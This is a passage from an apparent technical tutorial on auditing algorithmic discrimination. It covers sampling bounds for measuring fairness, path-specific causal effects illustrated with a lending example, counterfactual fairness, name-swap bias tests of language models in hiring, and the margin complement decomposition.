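| 10,000 | 0.129 (0.009) | 0.138 (0.020) | 0.138 (0.019) | 0.150 (0.066) | 0.150 (0.066) |

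The identity implies that the average error bias equals the average of DE_Dh minus the average of DE_D. It ranges from −0.010 for the support vector machine at 2,000 records to +0.021 for the same algorithm at 10,000. These values are small, so on average both algorithms roughly reproduced the discrimination in their data.

The averages don't show how much the classifiers varied. With 10,000 records, the discrimination in the data hardly changed from one training set to the next, with a standard deviation of 0.009. But the discrimination of the support vector machines trained on them had a standard deviation of 0.066, half as large as the effect itself. Such a spread can come only from error bias that differed between classifiers. One likely reason is that each attribute has only two values, so many people share the same features, and a slight shift in the classifier's boundary can reverse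 the decision for all of them. For a bank, which trains only one classifier, the spread matters more than the average.

The gap between DE_Dh and DE_Mh shrinks for the support vector machine, as it does for the decision tree, from 0.007 at 500 records to 0.001 at 2,000 and 0.000 at 10,000. These are differences between averages, so individual classifiers could have larger gaps that cancel out.

Discrimination is already present in this population, so these results do not demonstrate the case in the lending example, where the predictions are discriminatory even though the data are not. The paper demonstrates that case in a second experiment, using data whose labels the researchers had first corrected.

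### Sampling error for a fixed classifier

An auditor of a real classifier has only a sample of the population, so the measured difference in approval rates will differ somewhat from the population's. The size of the error depends on whether the classifier was fixed before sampling.

When a fixed classifier is applied to new applicants, the predicted labels within a group are independent 0s and 1s, and the approval rate is their average. By Hoeffding's inequality, the probability that the average over m records differs from its expected value by t or more is at most 2 exp(−2mt²). *Practical Estimation of the Bayes Optimal Fairness-Accuracy Tradeoff with Soft Labels* (2026) solves this bound for m, showing that ln(2/δ)/(2t²) records are enough to keep the probability of such an error to at most δ.

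A difference between two rates has two sources of error. Zhang and colleagues apply the inequality to each group, divide the permitted error t between the groups and combine the results. With n+ records from the advantaged group, n- from the protected group and n in total, the probability that the difference is off by more than t is at most

4 exp(−(n+ n- / n) t²).

They derive this bound for the officers' decisions, where it applies to the gap between DE_M and DE_D. It also holds for a classifier fixed in advance. With 10,000 fresh records, half from each group, and t = 0.05, the exponent is −2,500 × 0.0025 = −6.25, and the failure probability is at most 4 × 0.00193, or about 0.008. If the bank measured a difference of 0.30, it could be more than 99% confident that the true difference lay between 0.25 and 0.35. For 95% confidence, about 7,000 records are enough.

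A shorter argument does better. Hoeffding's inequality in its general form, which MathWorld's *Hoeffding Inequality* sets out, allows each term of a sum to have its own range. The difference in approval rates is itself such a sum, in which each advantaged applicant contributes at most 1/n+ and each protected applicant at most 1/n- in absolute value. Applying the inequality once, to the whole sum, gives a failure probability of at most

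2 exp(−2 (n+ n- / n) t²).

This doubles the exponent. The bound for 10,000 records drops from 0.008 to less than 0.00001, and about 3,000 records are enough for 95% confidence.

Both formulas hold for every possible pair of approval rates and every sample size, so they are conservative. The usual alternative is a confidence interval based on the normal distribution, which becomes accurate as the sample grows. *Targeted Learning for Inference on Data Fairness* (2025) builds such intervals for the fairness of the process that generated the data, rather than of a fitted model. For a plain difference between approval rates of 0.70 and 0.40, a 95% interval of plus or minus 0.05 requires about 1,400 records, split equally between the two groups.

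Equal groups require the fewest records. If the protected group makes up 5% of a random sample, n+ n- / n falls from 0.25n to 0.0475n, and the shorter argument requires about 15,500 records instead of about 3,000. *Information-Theoretic Generalization for Adaptive Learning Under Privacy and Fairness Constraints* (2026) gives a bound for learned classifiers that grows even faster, roughly with the inverse square of the smaller group's share. An auditor who can choose whom to sample can avoid most of this increase by drawing 1,500 people from each group, regardless of their shares of the population, because the measure compares rates within groups.

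### A classifier chosen on the same records

None of these formulas applies directly when the bank measures discrimination on the records it used for training, because the predictions for those records are no longer independent draws.

In an extreme case, the records include a unique customer number and the classifier can memorise it. It could then approve exactly 48% of each group in the training data but, outside it, approve everyone in the advantaged group and nobody else. DE_Dh would be 0 and DE_Mh would be 1, however many records the bank had.

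The standard solution is a uniform bound, which covers every classifier that the algorithm could have chosen. If the algorithm picks from a finite class H of |H| classifiers, the probability that the sample is misleading about at least one of them is at most the sum of the separate probabilities. This union bound multiplies the failure probability for a single classifier by |H| and makes no assumption about how the algorithm chose.

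For a finite class, Zhang and colleagues print the failure probability as

4 |H|² exp(−(n+ n- / n) t²).

With 1,000 candidate classifiers, t = 0.05 and equal groups, the printed bound falls to 0.05 at about 29,000 records. The square on |H| is unnecessary. The paper's proof gives 2|H| exp(−2n+ t²) for the advantaged group and the matching expression for the protected group, and combining the two as before produces 4|H| rather than 4|H|². The printed bound is still valid but larger than necessary. With |H| to the first power, about 18,000 records are enough. The shorter argument for the difference, combined with the union bound, reduces this to about 8,500.

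A later paper, *Auditing Fairness under Model Updates* (Ajarra and Basu, 2026), supports the correction. It studies an auditor who must find a replacement for a classifier. The replacement must come from a given class and preserve the original's difference in positive rates. The proof also takes a union bound over the class, and the number of classifiers appears to the first power.

Most algorithms choose from an infinite class. A linear classifier, for example, adds up weighted features and approves everyone above a cut-off, and the weights can be any real numbers. The union bound can still be useful here because many different weights produce the same decisions on a finite set of records, so only the number of distinct ways the class can label those records matters. In their original paper, Vapnik and Chervonenkis called the largest such number the growth function. On a line, rules of the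 form "at most a" can label r points in only r + 1 of the 2^r possible ways. Similarly, a bank that could choose only the income below which to refuse applicants could label r applicants in at most r + 1 ways.

The proof of a uniform bound, as *Statistical Learning Theory* (2008) outlines it, replaces the infinite class by its distinct labellings of a sample twice the original size, takes a union bound over those, and then applies an inequality like Hoeffding's to each. This succeeds if the number of labellings grows only polynomially with the number of records. The VC dimension, d, named after Vapnik and Chervonenkis, summarises the growth. It is the largest number of points that the class can label in every possible way. With Zhang and colleagues' formula for infinite classes, the failure probability is at most

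4 [(2e n+)^d + (2e n-)^d] / d^d × exp(−(n+ n- / n) t²).

With income as the label, the Adult experiment has ten inputs, and linear classifiers with ten inputs have a VC dimension of 11. For t = 0.05 and equal groups, the formula falls to 0.05 at about 198,000 records. Below about 193,000 records it exceeds 1 and provides no information. The largest training set in the experiment had only 10,000 people, but the discrimination in the relabelled data was already a good estimate on average. The formula has to hold even for the worst population and the worst algorithm, neither of which was in the experiment.

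Even 198,000 records may be too few, because versions of the theorem differ in the constant in the exponent. For equal groups, the exponent in Ajarra and Basu's uniform bound is one eighth of the printed exponent. Using it in the formula, with the rest unchanged, would raise the requirement to about 1.9 million records. Ajarra and Basu also show that the VC dimension can overstate the problem's difficulty. With gender and age as the only inputs, linear classifiers have a VC dimension of 3. But any three points that can receive every labelling must include both genders, since people of the same gender lie on a single line. Many of the labellings also have the same effect on the difference between the groups. Counting only labellings with different effects gives a smaller dimension, though the number of records required still grows in proportion to this dimension.

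Flexible classifiers require far more data. Ten inputs with two values each define 1,024 kinds of applicant, and a decision tree of unlimited depth can classify each kind separately, so there are 2^1024 possible classifiers. Even with the corrected union bound in Zhang and colleagues' formula, the bank would need more than a million records.

### The theorem on discrimination in prediction

Zhang and colleagues' main theorem joins the uniform bound to the identity for error bias. Write δ(t) for the failure probability in the formulas above. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ(t),

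|DE_Mh| ≤ |DE_D + error bias| + t.

They conclude that neither clean data nor a classifier with balanced errors is enough by itself; the sum of the two terms has to be small. In the lending example, the first term is 0 and the second is 0.30. In the Adult data, the first is about 0.13, and a perfectly balanced classifier would preserve all of it.

The theorem separates the sources of the discrimination but does not estimate it more precisely. DE_D plus the error bias equals DE_Dh, which the bank can calculate by comparing the predicted approval rates. The separate terms help the bank decide what to change, since DE_D concerns its records and the error bias concerns its classifier. The sampling allowance t is the same whether the bank adds the two terms or calculates DE_Dh directly, and it covers only sampling error. If group membership and income shared a cause, the estimate would approach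 the wrong quantity as the bank added records.

### What a held-out audit sample buys

The gap between the two kinds of bound is a reason to audit on records not used in training. The following table gives the number of records needed to estimate the total effect to within 0.05 with 95% confidence when the groups are the same size.

| Records and classifier | Zhang and colleagues' formula | Hoeffding applied to the difference |
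|---|---|---|
| Fresh records, any fixed classifier | 7,000 | 3,000 |
| Training records, 1,000 candidates | 29,000 | 8,500 |
| Training records, linear with VC dimension 11 | 198,000 | not calculated |

The classifier's complexity no longer matters on fresh records, so the first row holds for both a single cut-off on income and a neural network with billions of parameters. *Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes* (2026) makes the same point about auditors who can query a model but not inspect it. If they estimate each group's positive rate directly, the number of queries per group grows with 1/t² and does not depend on the class of models. It does depend on the class if they first try to reconstruct the model.

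Adding groups also increases the number of records needed per group only modestly. *Fairness in the Eyes of the Data* (2020) certifies a fixed model by applying Hoeffding's inequality to each group in a test set and taking a union bound over the groups. By its formula, if the observed rates are equal, certifying that no two groups' rates differ by more than 0.05 takes about 4,060 records per group for two groups and about 5,350 per group for ten.

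Langford (2005), in *Tutorial on Practical Prediction Theory for Classification*, argued that researchers should change how they report classification results and use bounds based on a test set of fresh records. The usual objection is that records set aside for testing can't be used for training. Bax and Le (2015), in *Some Theory For Practical Classifier Validation*, describe a way around this. The bank would train a first classifier on part of the data, test it on the rest, then train a final classifier on all the data and measure how often the two disagree. The final classifier's error rate can exceed the first's by at most the rate of disagreement. The same reasoning works for discrimination. If the two classifiers disagree on 1% of the advantaged group and 2% of the protected group, their total effects differ by at most 0.03.

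A bank may not face this trade-off for the total effect. Measuring DE_Mh requires no recorded decisions, so the bank can train the classifier on every labelled record and audit it on new applications that no one has decided yet. The bank still needs to know the applicants' group membership, which lenders often do not collect. To calculate the error bias on the same applicants, it also needs officers' decisions about them.

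A sample counts as fresh only until the bank uses it to choose the classifier. If the bank compares 20 versions that it fixed beforehand, the union bound raises the requirement from about 3,000 records to about 5,350. If it keeps adjusting one version until the measured difference looks acceptable, the audit sample becomes training data, and the uniform bounds apply again.

The certificate also covers only the classifier that the auditor tested. *Fairness Auditing* (2026) considers a company that passes an audit and then deploys a different classifier, which matches the first on every audited record but may make any prediction on other records. This is the memorising classifier again, but built on purpose. A larger sample does little to limit the company unless it covers a sizeable part of the population, and 3,000 applicants are a small part of a large bank's customers. The auditor must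 either verify that the deployed classifier is the audited one or draw new applicants after deployment and measure again.

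## Measuring direct and indirect discrimination

The total effect of group membership on approval is 0 when the officers decide and 0.30 when the classifier does. But someone who thinks a lender may properly consider income would prefer the classifier, because it treats applicants with the same income alike, whereas the officers favoured protected applicants. The total effect doesn't show this because, in the officers' decisions, the direct influence of group membership and its influence through income cancel out. Zhang and colleagues separated these two influences for recorded decisions in their earlier causal framework, and the same method works in M_h.

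### Path-specific effects

A causal path is a chain of arrows leading from C to L. A path-specific effect is the effect of C carried only along a chosen set of paths, π. Start with everyone in the protected group, then change the group to c+, but let the change pass only along the paths in π. Every other path still carries c-. The effect is the resulting change in the approval rate:

P(L = 1 | do(c+ along π, c- along all other paths)) − P(L = 1 | do(c-)).

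If π contains every path, this is the total effect. If π contains only the arrow from C to L, this is the direct effect, which is how much decisions about protected applicants would change if the officers believed that these applicants belonged to the advantaged group. The effect through income is how much those decisions would change if protected applicants had the incomes they would have had as members of c+, while the officers still treated them as members of c-. *Fair Inference on Outcomes* (Nabi and Shpitser, 2018) compares separating effects in this way to using a nicotine patch, which delivers nicotine without the smoke.

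To calculate a path-specific effect, write out the truncated factorization for do(c-), which has one factor for each variable. Then put c+ in place of c- in the factor of each variable where a path in π leaves C. For the direct effect that is the factor for the label, and for the effect through income it is the factor for income:

Direct effect = Σ_z P(L = 1 | c+, z) × P(z | c-) − P(L = 1 | c-)

Effect through income = Σ_z P(L = 1 | c-, z) × P(z | c+) − P(L = 1 | c-)

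The same two formulas work with many features if z stands for all the features that feed into the decision and π in the second formula contains every path except the direct one. To follow only some of the features, the analyst switches only their factors. Suppose that group membership influences both income and postcode, R, and that neither of these influences the other. The effect through postcode alone is then

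Σ P(L = 1 | c-, z, r) × P(z | c-) × P(r | c+) − P(L = 1 | c-),

where the sum runs over all combinations of income and postcode.

### Justified and unjustified features

The formulas can be used to measure the effect along any set of paths, but the analyst has to decide which paths amount to discrimination. Zhang and colleagues ask the analyst to list the features that have no objective justification as grounds for the decision. They call these redlining attributes, after the practice of refusing loans to people in certain neighbourhoods. In their loan example, postcode is a redlining attribute because it reflects the racial make-up of an area, while income is a legitimate ground. Indirect discrimination is the effect along all paths that pass through at least one redlining attribute. This is narrower than the whole indirect effect, which also includes acceptable paths, as Makhlouf and colleagues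 point out.

The list depends on the decision as well as the feature. Nabi and Shpitser give the example of a strength test that men pass more often than women. An employer could reasonably use it to hire construction workers but not accountants. They also quote a US appeals court's 1996 question, which concerns only the direct effect: would an employer have acted the same way if the employee had been of a different race and "everything else had been the same"?

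In *Causal Modeling-Based Discrimination Discovery and Removal*, the longer journal version of their framework, Zhang, Wu and Wu measured the effect of sex in two census datasets, with marital status as the redlining attribute. In the Adult data, where the label is a high income, the direct effect was 0.025 and the effect through marital status was 0.175. In the 2001 Dutch census, where the label is a person's occupation, the direct effect was 0.220 and the effect through marital status was 0.001. They used a threshold of 0.05, taken from 1975 British legislation on sex discrimination. By that standard, women faced only indirect discrimination in the Adult data and only direct discrimination in the Dutch data. The finding of indirect discrimination in the Adult data assumes that marital status is an illegitimate ground.

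### The lending example in both models

Under the officers, changing the group from c- to c+ has these effects:

Direct effect = (0.4 × 0.60 + 0.6 × 0.20) − 0.48 = −0.12

Effect through income = (0.7 × 0.75 + 0.3 × 0.30) − 0.48 = 0.135

If the officers had treated protected applicants as they treated advantaged ones, the protected group's approval rate would have been 12 percentage points lower. With the advantaged group's incomes, protected applicants would have had an approval rate 13.5 points higher.

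In M_h, the classifier h(c, z), which is always 0 or 1, takes the place of P(L = 1 | c, z):

Direct effect = Σ_z [h(c+, z) − h(c-, z)] × P(z | c-)

Effect through income = Σ_z h(c-, z) × [P(z | c+) − P(z | c-)]

The lending classifier gives the same decision for both groups at each income level, so every term of the direct effect is 0. It approves only people with a high income, so the effect through income is 0.70 − 0.40 = 0.30.

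| Effect of changing c- to c+ | Officers (M) | Classifier (M_h) |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | −0.12 | 0 |
| Through income | 0.135 | 0.30 |
| Total | 0 | 0.30 |

The classifier removes the officers' preference for protected applicants but more than doubles the effect of the income gap. Between low and high income, the approval rate for protected applicants rises by 45 points under the officers and by 100 points under the classifier. The same 30-point gap in the share of high earners therefore has an effect of 13.5 points on approvals under the officers and 30 points under the classifier. Those 30 points count as discrimination only if income is not a justified ground for the decision.

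Knowing h makes the measurement easier. To estimate how the officers would have treated protected applicants as members of c+, the analyst needs records of advantaged applicants with the same features, and there may be none when there are many features. The analyst can run the classifier on any combination of inputs. But the analyst must still estimate the distribution of features, and measuring the effect through income still requires assuming that group membership causes the whole income gap.

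### Why the parts need not add up

The officers' direct effect and their effect through income sum to 0.015, although the total effect is 0, because the officers respond to income differently in the two groups. A high income is worth 45 percentage points for a protected applicant and 40 for an advantaged one. The effect through income is calculated using the officers' treatment of protected applicants, and the 5-point difference over an income gap of 0.30 comes to 0.015.

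To get parts that add up, change one thing at a time. Start with the protected group's approval rate of 0.48. If the officers now treat these applicants as members of c+, the rate falls to 0.36. If the applicants then also get the incomes of c+, the rate rises to 0.48 again. The first step is the direct effect, −0.12. The second step, 0.12, is the effect through income under the treatment given to c+, which is minus the indirect effect of going the other way, from c+ to c-. This gives the general formula that Pearl (2001), in *Direct and Indirect Effects*, proved:

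Total effect (c- to c+) = direct effect (c- to c+) − indirect effect (c+ to c-).

For the officers this is −0.12 − (−0.12) = 0. The steps can also be reversed, so that changing incomes raises the rate to 0.615 and changing the treatment then lowers it to 0.48. Both orders are correct, but one assigns 0.12 to income and the other 0.135, so a report of an indirect effect has to state the direction. Some papers avoid the minus sign by building it into the definition. Nabi and Shpitser, for example, define the indirect effect as the second step, so the direct and indirect effects always sum to the total.

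The gap can be much larger than 0.015, for example with a classifier that approves only advantaged applicants with a high income. Its direct effect is 0.40, because 40% of protected applicants have a high income and would get the loan as members of c+. Its effect through income is 0, because it refuses protected applicants whatever they earn. The total effect is 0.70, so an auditor who added the two parts would miss 0.30, which arises only when group and income change together. As Zhang and colleagues note, the parts add up to the total effect if all the equations in the model are linear and π contains every indirect path. They also add up for the lending classifier, because it ignores group membership.

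### When the records cannot determine an effect

Under the Markovian assumption, the direct effect can always be computed from the records, but the effect through an unjustified feature sometimes can't be, because a justified path and an unjustified path may start with the same arrow and then separate.

Suppose that income also influences where people live, and that a new classifier approves only high-income applicants from favoured postcodes. The bank accepts income as a ground for decisions, but not postcode. The unjustified path runs from group to income to postcode to decision, and the justified path runs from group to income to decision. Measuring the effect along the unjustified path alone means giving a protected applicant the postcode they would have had with their c+ income, while the decision still uses their c- income. This requires knowing how often each pair of c+ and c- incomes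 occurs in the same person, but the records contain only one income per person.

A variable that needs two values at once in this way is called a recanting witness, after a witness who gives two versions of the same events. The pattern is also called the kite, after the shape of the graph around the variable. A path-specific effect can be computed from the records if and only if no such variable exists.

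A numerical example shows how much the missing information matters. Suppose 80% of high-income applicants and 30% of low-income ones live in favoured postcodes. The classifier then approves 0.4 × 0.8 = 32% of the protected group. Under the equations used earlier for individual cases, everyone with a high income as a member of c- would also have one as a member of c+, so their postcodes would stay as good as before. The classifier refuses everyone else, so the effect through postcode is 0. But the same records also fit a population in which 10% of people would have a high income in either group, 30% only in c- and 60% only in c+. Approval would then fall to 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 17%, an effect of −0.15. The true effect could be anywhere from −0.15 to 0.

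Zhang and colleagues therefore bound the effect. For the upper bound, they replace the probability of approval with its highest value over everything that the unknown pairs could affect, and for the lower bound with its lowest value. In this example, that means giving everyone a favoured postcode for the upper bound and giving nobody one for the lower. The bounds are 0.40 − 0.32 = 0.08 and 0 − 0.32 = −0.32, which are valid but wider than necessary. *PC-Fairness* (2019) finds the tightest possible bounds by searching over all causal models that agree with the data. Both the data and the effect are linear functions of the unknown probabilities, so the search is a linear programme, a standard kind of optimisation problem.

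Five features in the Adult data pose this problem, though marital status does not. Zhang and colleagues treated each of the five in turn as the unjustified feature and obtained the following bounds on the indirect effect of sex.

| Unjustified feature | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| Education | −0.114 | 0.361 |
| Weekly hours | −0.027 | 0.072 |
| Occupation | −0.069 | 0.039 |
| Relationship | −0.086 | 0.015 |
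| Type of employer | −0.014 | 0.016 |

For the last three, the upper bound is below 0.05, so the researchers could rule out indirect discrimination against women at that threshold without knowing the exact effect. For education and hours, they could not decide.

Their earlier framework dealt with kites by deleting arrows from the graph until the effect could be computed. Nabi and Shpitser objected that this amounts to "redefining success", since a repair that works in an altered model may not work in the real world. They suggest collecting the missing data where possible, or using bounds. A third option is to measure a larger set of paths whose combined effect can be computed. That combined effect bounds the effect of interest only if all the paths in the larger set push the decision in the same direction.

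### Withholding the protected attribute

Withholding C from the classifier makes the direct effect in M_h exactly 0, but the effect through the features remains. In the version of the lending system that approves each applicant with a probability equal to the classifier's score, a score that takes group into account gives a direct effect of −0.12 and an effect through income of 0.135, the same as under the officers. If the bank withholds group membership and the groups are the same size, the direct effect is 0 and the effect through income falls only to about 0.116, which is then the total effect.

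Nabi and Shpitser reported a direct effect of race for COMPAS, a tool that predicts reoffending, even though COMPAS does not use race. They fitted a model of its scores from prior convictions, age and gender, and estimated that a white defendant's odds of reoffending would be 2.1 times as high if he or she were African-American. This is consistent with the result for M_h, because their calculation required only that predictions match the fitted scores on average among people with the same convictions, age and gender, and let predictions vary with race around that average. If they had written the race-blind score itself into the model, the ratio would have been exactly 1, and any influence of race on the score would have come through its inputs.

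### Error rates divided by path

So far the label has been a decision. When it is an outcome, such as reoffending, an auditor may want to divide up a difference in error rates instead of a difference in approvals. Zhang and Bareinboim define three measures for this, each for people with a given true outcome. Take defendants who do not reoffend (L = 0), let L̂ = 1 be a prediction that they will, and let c+ stand for white and c- for African-American defendants. The false positive rate of white defendants is the baseline for all three measures:

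- The direct error rate is the change described earlier, when only the race in the classifier's input switches to c-.
- For the indirect error rate, race stays at c+ in the classifier's input, but features that race influences, such as prior convictions, take the values they would have had under c-.
- The spurious error rate compares African-American defendants with white ones after setting race to c+ for both, in the classifier's input and in everything that race influences. Any remaining difference comes from characteristics that go along with race but that race does not cause.

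The measures combine in the same way as Pearl's effects, with one more term:

The difference in false positive rates between c- and c+, P(L̂ = 1 | c-, L = 0) − P(L̂ = 1 | c+, L = 0), equals the direct term (c+ to c-) minus the indirect term (c- to c+) minus the spurious term (c- to c+).

The direct and indirect terms here both refer to white defendants who do not reoffend. The formula holds for any classifier and any causal model. Estimating the terms is harder, because selecting people by their outcome creates new associations among the causes of that outcome. Zhang and Bareinboim's condition requires a set of recorded variables that blocks every non-causal path between the classifier's features and either race or the outcome. In their COMPAS model, a classifier that uses prior convictions fails this condition because prior convictions directly influence reoffending, and no third variable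 can block a direct arrow.

Their learning procedure therefore begins by choosing features. It adds one feature at a time, picking the one that most improves prediction among those that keep the three measures estimable, and drops features that no longer help. It then fits the most accurate classifier that keeps each measure within a limit the user sets.

An experiment on synthetic data compared this approach with equalizing error rates directly. An unconstrained classifier had a difference in false positive rates of −0.476, to which the direct path contributed +0.381. A second classifier, trained to halve the difference, reached −0.238, but its direct contribution rose to +0.620. That rise accounts for the entire improvement, so the second classifier reduced the overall disparity by using group membership more. A third classifier, trained to halve each part separately, also reached −0.238,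 with contributions of +0.191 from the direct path, −0.194 from the indirect and −0.236 from the spurious. Accuracy was 90.4% for the first two classifiers and 90.1% for the third.

Measuring and limiting the direct effect reduced accuracy more on the real COMPAS data. With prior convictions among the features, an unconstrained classifier was 74.6% accurate and had a gap of 0.077 in false positive rates. Constraining the gap reduced it to 0.005 and accuracy to 73.7%, but the researchers could not measure the direct effect until they removed prior convictions. It was then −0.066 for an unconstrained classifier and 0.015 for one with nearly equal error rates, which still exceeded their limit of 0.01. Their own procedure brought it to −0.001, with an accuracy of 72.1%, which is 2.5 points below that of the best classifier.

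### Counterfactual fairness

All these measures are averages over groups of people. Counterfactual fairness, a definition from 2017, applies to one person. It requires that, given everything recorded about an applicant, the prediction would be the same if the applicant had belonged to the other group, with all the consequences for the applicant's features.

*The Fairness Field Guide* (2022) classifies this definition and the others by which causal paths the analyst includes and what the analyst treats as known about the person. Including all paths and treating nothing as known gives the total effect. Counterfactual fairness also includes all paths, but treats the person's group and features as known. Including only the indirect paths, with the same information known, measures indirect discrimination against one individual.

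The lending classifier is not counterfactually fair. Under the equations used earlier, half of the protected applicants it refused for a low income would have a high income as members of c+ and would get the loan. Other equations that fit the same records give a share anywhere between a half and 100%. The bank can therefore be certain that some applicants were refused because of their group membership, but it cannot tell from its records which ones or exactly how many. The linear programme in *PC-Fairness* also produces bounds for cases like this, because it covers any choice of paths and any known facts about the person.

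The definition covers only causal paths, so it leaves out the spurious part of a disparity, as Zhang and Bareinboim note. For example, if region influences both religion and income, a classifier that relies on income could be counterfactually fair with respect to religion and still approve one religious group far more often than another.

### Tests that swap the stated group

An auditor can often run a classifier twice on the same application, changing only the stated group. The difference between the outputs is h(c+, z) − h(c-, z), and its average over the protected group's actual applications is the direct effect in M_h. The test requires no causal graph because the applicants' other features stay as they are. It also measures the effect for each person, which is impossible with human officers because nobody can make an officer decide the same application as if for the first time.

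Nabi and Shpitser make the same connection for experiments in which researchers send employers identical résumés under different names, using the name as a proxy for race. Researchers now run such experiments on language models, AI systems that read and write text. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) tested fourteen models released between May 2023 and April 2026. For each of about 6,000 real US job advertisements, they built four pairs of fictitious candidates, or 24,024 pairs in all. The two candidates in a pair had the same education, work history, age and gender, but one had a distinctively Black name and the other a distinctively White one. The researchers had each model act as a hiring manager and answer yes or no on whether to offer a phone interview, using a setting that removes randomness from its answers.

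The oldest model, GPT-3.5-turbo, answered yes for White names 2.12 percentage points more often than for Black names. An earlier field experiment with human recruiters at 108 large US companies found a gap of 1.6 points. Of the thirteen newer models, nine favoured Black names, by 0.4 to 3.0 points, and four showed no significant gap. Two of the nine gaps are no longer significant after a correction for the number of models tested.

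Llama-3.1-8B had the largest net gap in favour of Black names, at 3 points, but it gave different answers to the two candidates in 3,643 pairs, or 15% of the total. The net gap is smaller because differences in opposite directions cancel out. The 15% is the more relevant figure for an employer that cares about equal treatment of each candidate.

Such a test measures the direct effect for the profiles the researchers chose, which may differ from those of real applicants. More importantly, it holds the features fixed, so it cannot detect any effect that runs through them. In the lending example, a bank could swap the stated group on every application without changing any decision, even if it approves 70% of one group and 40% of the other.

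When the input is text, it is also uncertain what counts as the stated group. In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) changed several gender cues at once in 2,484 résumés, including names, pronouns and adjectives such as "decisive" for men and "empathetic" for women. Five models estimated a salary for each version in two recruiting roles. The average was higher for the male version in all ten combinations of model and role, by 0.98% to 2.82%. In a follow-up on 300 résumés, they varied the cues separately. Where they could detect an effect of name, title and pronouns, it accounted for roughly a third to three fifths of the gap, and the adjectives accounted for the rest. In causal terms, the adjectives are features that gender may influence, so the combined swap measures the direct effect together with one indirect path.

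The choice of cue can change the conclusion. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) cites a study of 14.8 million prompts in which different cues for the same group produced biases of different sizes and directions. It also cites a preregistered test of name swaps in hiring, lending and medical triage, in which none of the 36 planned comparisons remained significant after correction.

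Changing a feature instead of the group tests one step of an indirect path. *Hidden in the Reasons* (2026) did this by switching the census tract in real US mortgage applications between a mostly White area and a minority one. One of the four language models it tested showed almost no gap in decisions. But when that model refused both versions of an application, it gave more reasons, and different ones, for the version from the minority tract. To estimate the effect of race on approvals from a tract swap, an auditor would also need to know how race influences where applicants live.

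In *PopResume*, Yu, Park and Moon (2026) divided the effect of a protected attribute on a model's scores between two whole causal paths, one through job qualifications and one through demographic proxies. They built 60,800 résumés for five occupations, with attributes that vary together as they do in the US population, instead of inserting a group label into otherwise identical documents. Across eight models, they found five patterns of discrimination that a comparison of overall scores does not reveal.

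## Separating what the classifier inherits from what it adds

An auditor who finds discrimination in a classifier's decisions will want to know where it came from. If the classifier inherited it from the records, the people who made those records share the responsibility. If building the classifier added it, cleaning the records may not help. The error bias measures the added part, but does not show which causal path it follows or which step of building the classifier produced it.

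### A hiring gap of 2 points that becomes 100

In the main example of *Mind the Gap*, Plecko and Bareinboim describe a company that automates its hiring. Human managers have hired 51% of male applicants (c+) and 49% of female applicants (c-), and the records contain no feature besides gender. The company trains a score, S, to estimate the probability that the managers would have hired an applicant. The best possible score is 0.51 for every man and 0.49 for every woman. The company then hires everyone with a score of at least one half, so it hires all of the men and none of the women, and the gap in hiring rates grows from 2 percentage points to 100.

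A cut-off can also shrink a gap. If the managers had hired 95% of men and 55% of women, the same rule would hire everybody, and the 40-point gap would disappear. In both cases the decision depends only on whether a score is above or below the cut-off, not by how much.

Results this extreme are also sensitive to chance. If the company had records of only 1,000 women, their recorded hiring rate would reach 50% or more by chance about 27% of the time, and the company would then hire every woman. Real employers also have limited vacancies, and they consider many features, so scores vary within each group. The lending population is slightly more realistic because it has two scores in each group.

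### The margin complement

To measure what the cut-off does, Plecko and Bareinboim define the margin complement of a person with score S, given a cut-off t, as

margin complement = 1(S ≥ t) − S,

where 1(S ≥ t) is 1 if the score reaches the cut-off and 0 if it does not. In the hiring example it is 1 − 0.51 = 0.49 for each man and 0 − 0.49 = −0.49 for each woman. The difference of 0.98, added to the difference of 0.02 in the scores, gives the total gap of 1.

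By definition, each person's decision is the score plus the margin complement. The same is therefore true of any average, including an average after an intervention. This means that every causal effect on the decision is the effect on the score plus the effect on the margin complement. Plecko and Bareinboim apply this to the direct, indirect and spurious parts of a disparity:

The difference in positive decisions between c+ and c- equals the direct effect minus the indirect effect minus the spurious effect. Each of these three effects is the sum of an effect on S and an effect on the margin complement.

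The direct effects run from c- to c+ and the other effects from c+ to c-, hence the minus signs.

Their second theorem shows that the direct, indirect and spurious effects on the score each equal the corresponding effect on the label, provided there is no hidden confounding and the score is the best one available. Such a score equals the share of people with a positive label for each combination of group and features, P(L = 1 | c, z). The formulas for the label's direct and indirect effects use only these shares and the distribution of the features, so replacing the label with the score leaves them unchanged. The same argument covers the spurious effect. Any difference between the effects on the decisions and those on the label therefore comes from the cut-off.

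This argument fails if the score omits group membership or fits the records badly.

### The lending example, path by path

The lending classifier approves applicants whose score is at least one half. If the score takes group into account, it equals the officers' approval rate for each kind of applicant.

| | Score | Decision | Margin complement |
|---|---|---|---|
| c+, high income | 0.60 | 1 | 0.40 |
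| c+, low income | 0.20 | 0 | −0.20 |
| c-, high income | 0.75 | 1 | 0.25 |
| c-, low income | 0.30 | 0 | −0.30 |

The average margin complement is 0.7 × 0.40 − 0.3 × 0.20 = 0.22 in the advantaged group and 0.4 × 0.25 − 0.6 × 0.30 = −0.08 in the protected group. The difference is 0.30, which is also the error bias.

For any classifier that applies a cut-off to the best score, a group's average margin complement is its rate of positive decisions minus its average best score. The average best score equals the group's rate of positive labels. The difference between the groups in average margin complement is therefore the discrimination in the decisions minus the discrimination in the labels, which is the error bias.

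The margin complement adds a division by path. The following table uses the version of the indirect effect that makes the parts add up.

| Effect of changing c- to c+ | Inherited from the labels | Added by the cut-off | Classifier's decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | −0.12 | 0.12 | 0 |
| Through income | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.30 |
| Total | 0 | 0.30 | 0.30 |

The cut-off adds 0.12 on the direct path, which cancels the officers' preference for protected applicants, and 0.18 on the path through income, which makes an existing disadvantage larger. An auditor who reported only the total of 0.30 would hide this difference. Changing incomes before treatment splits the same total slightly differently, into 0.135 and 0.165.

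The division also depends on which score the bank uses, even when the decisions are identical. Suppose the bank leaves group membership out of the score and the groups are the same size. High-income applicants then score 0.655 and low-income applicants 0.267, so the same people get loans. In an appendix, Plecko and Bareinboim extend the decomposition to scores other than the best available one. They add a term for the difference between the effects on the actual score and the effects on the best one.

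| Effect of changing c- to c+ | Labels | Withholding group | Cut-off | Decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | −0.12 | 0.12 | 0 | 0 |
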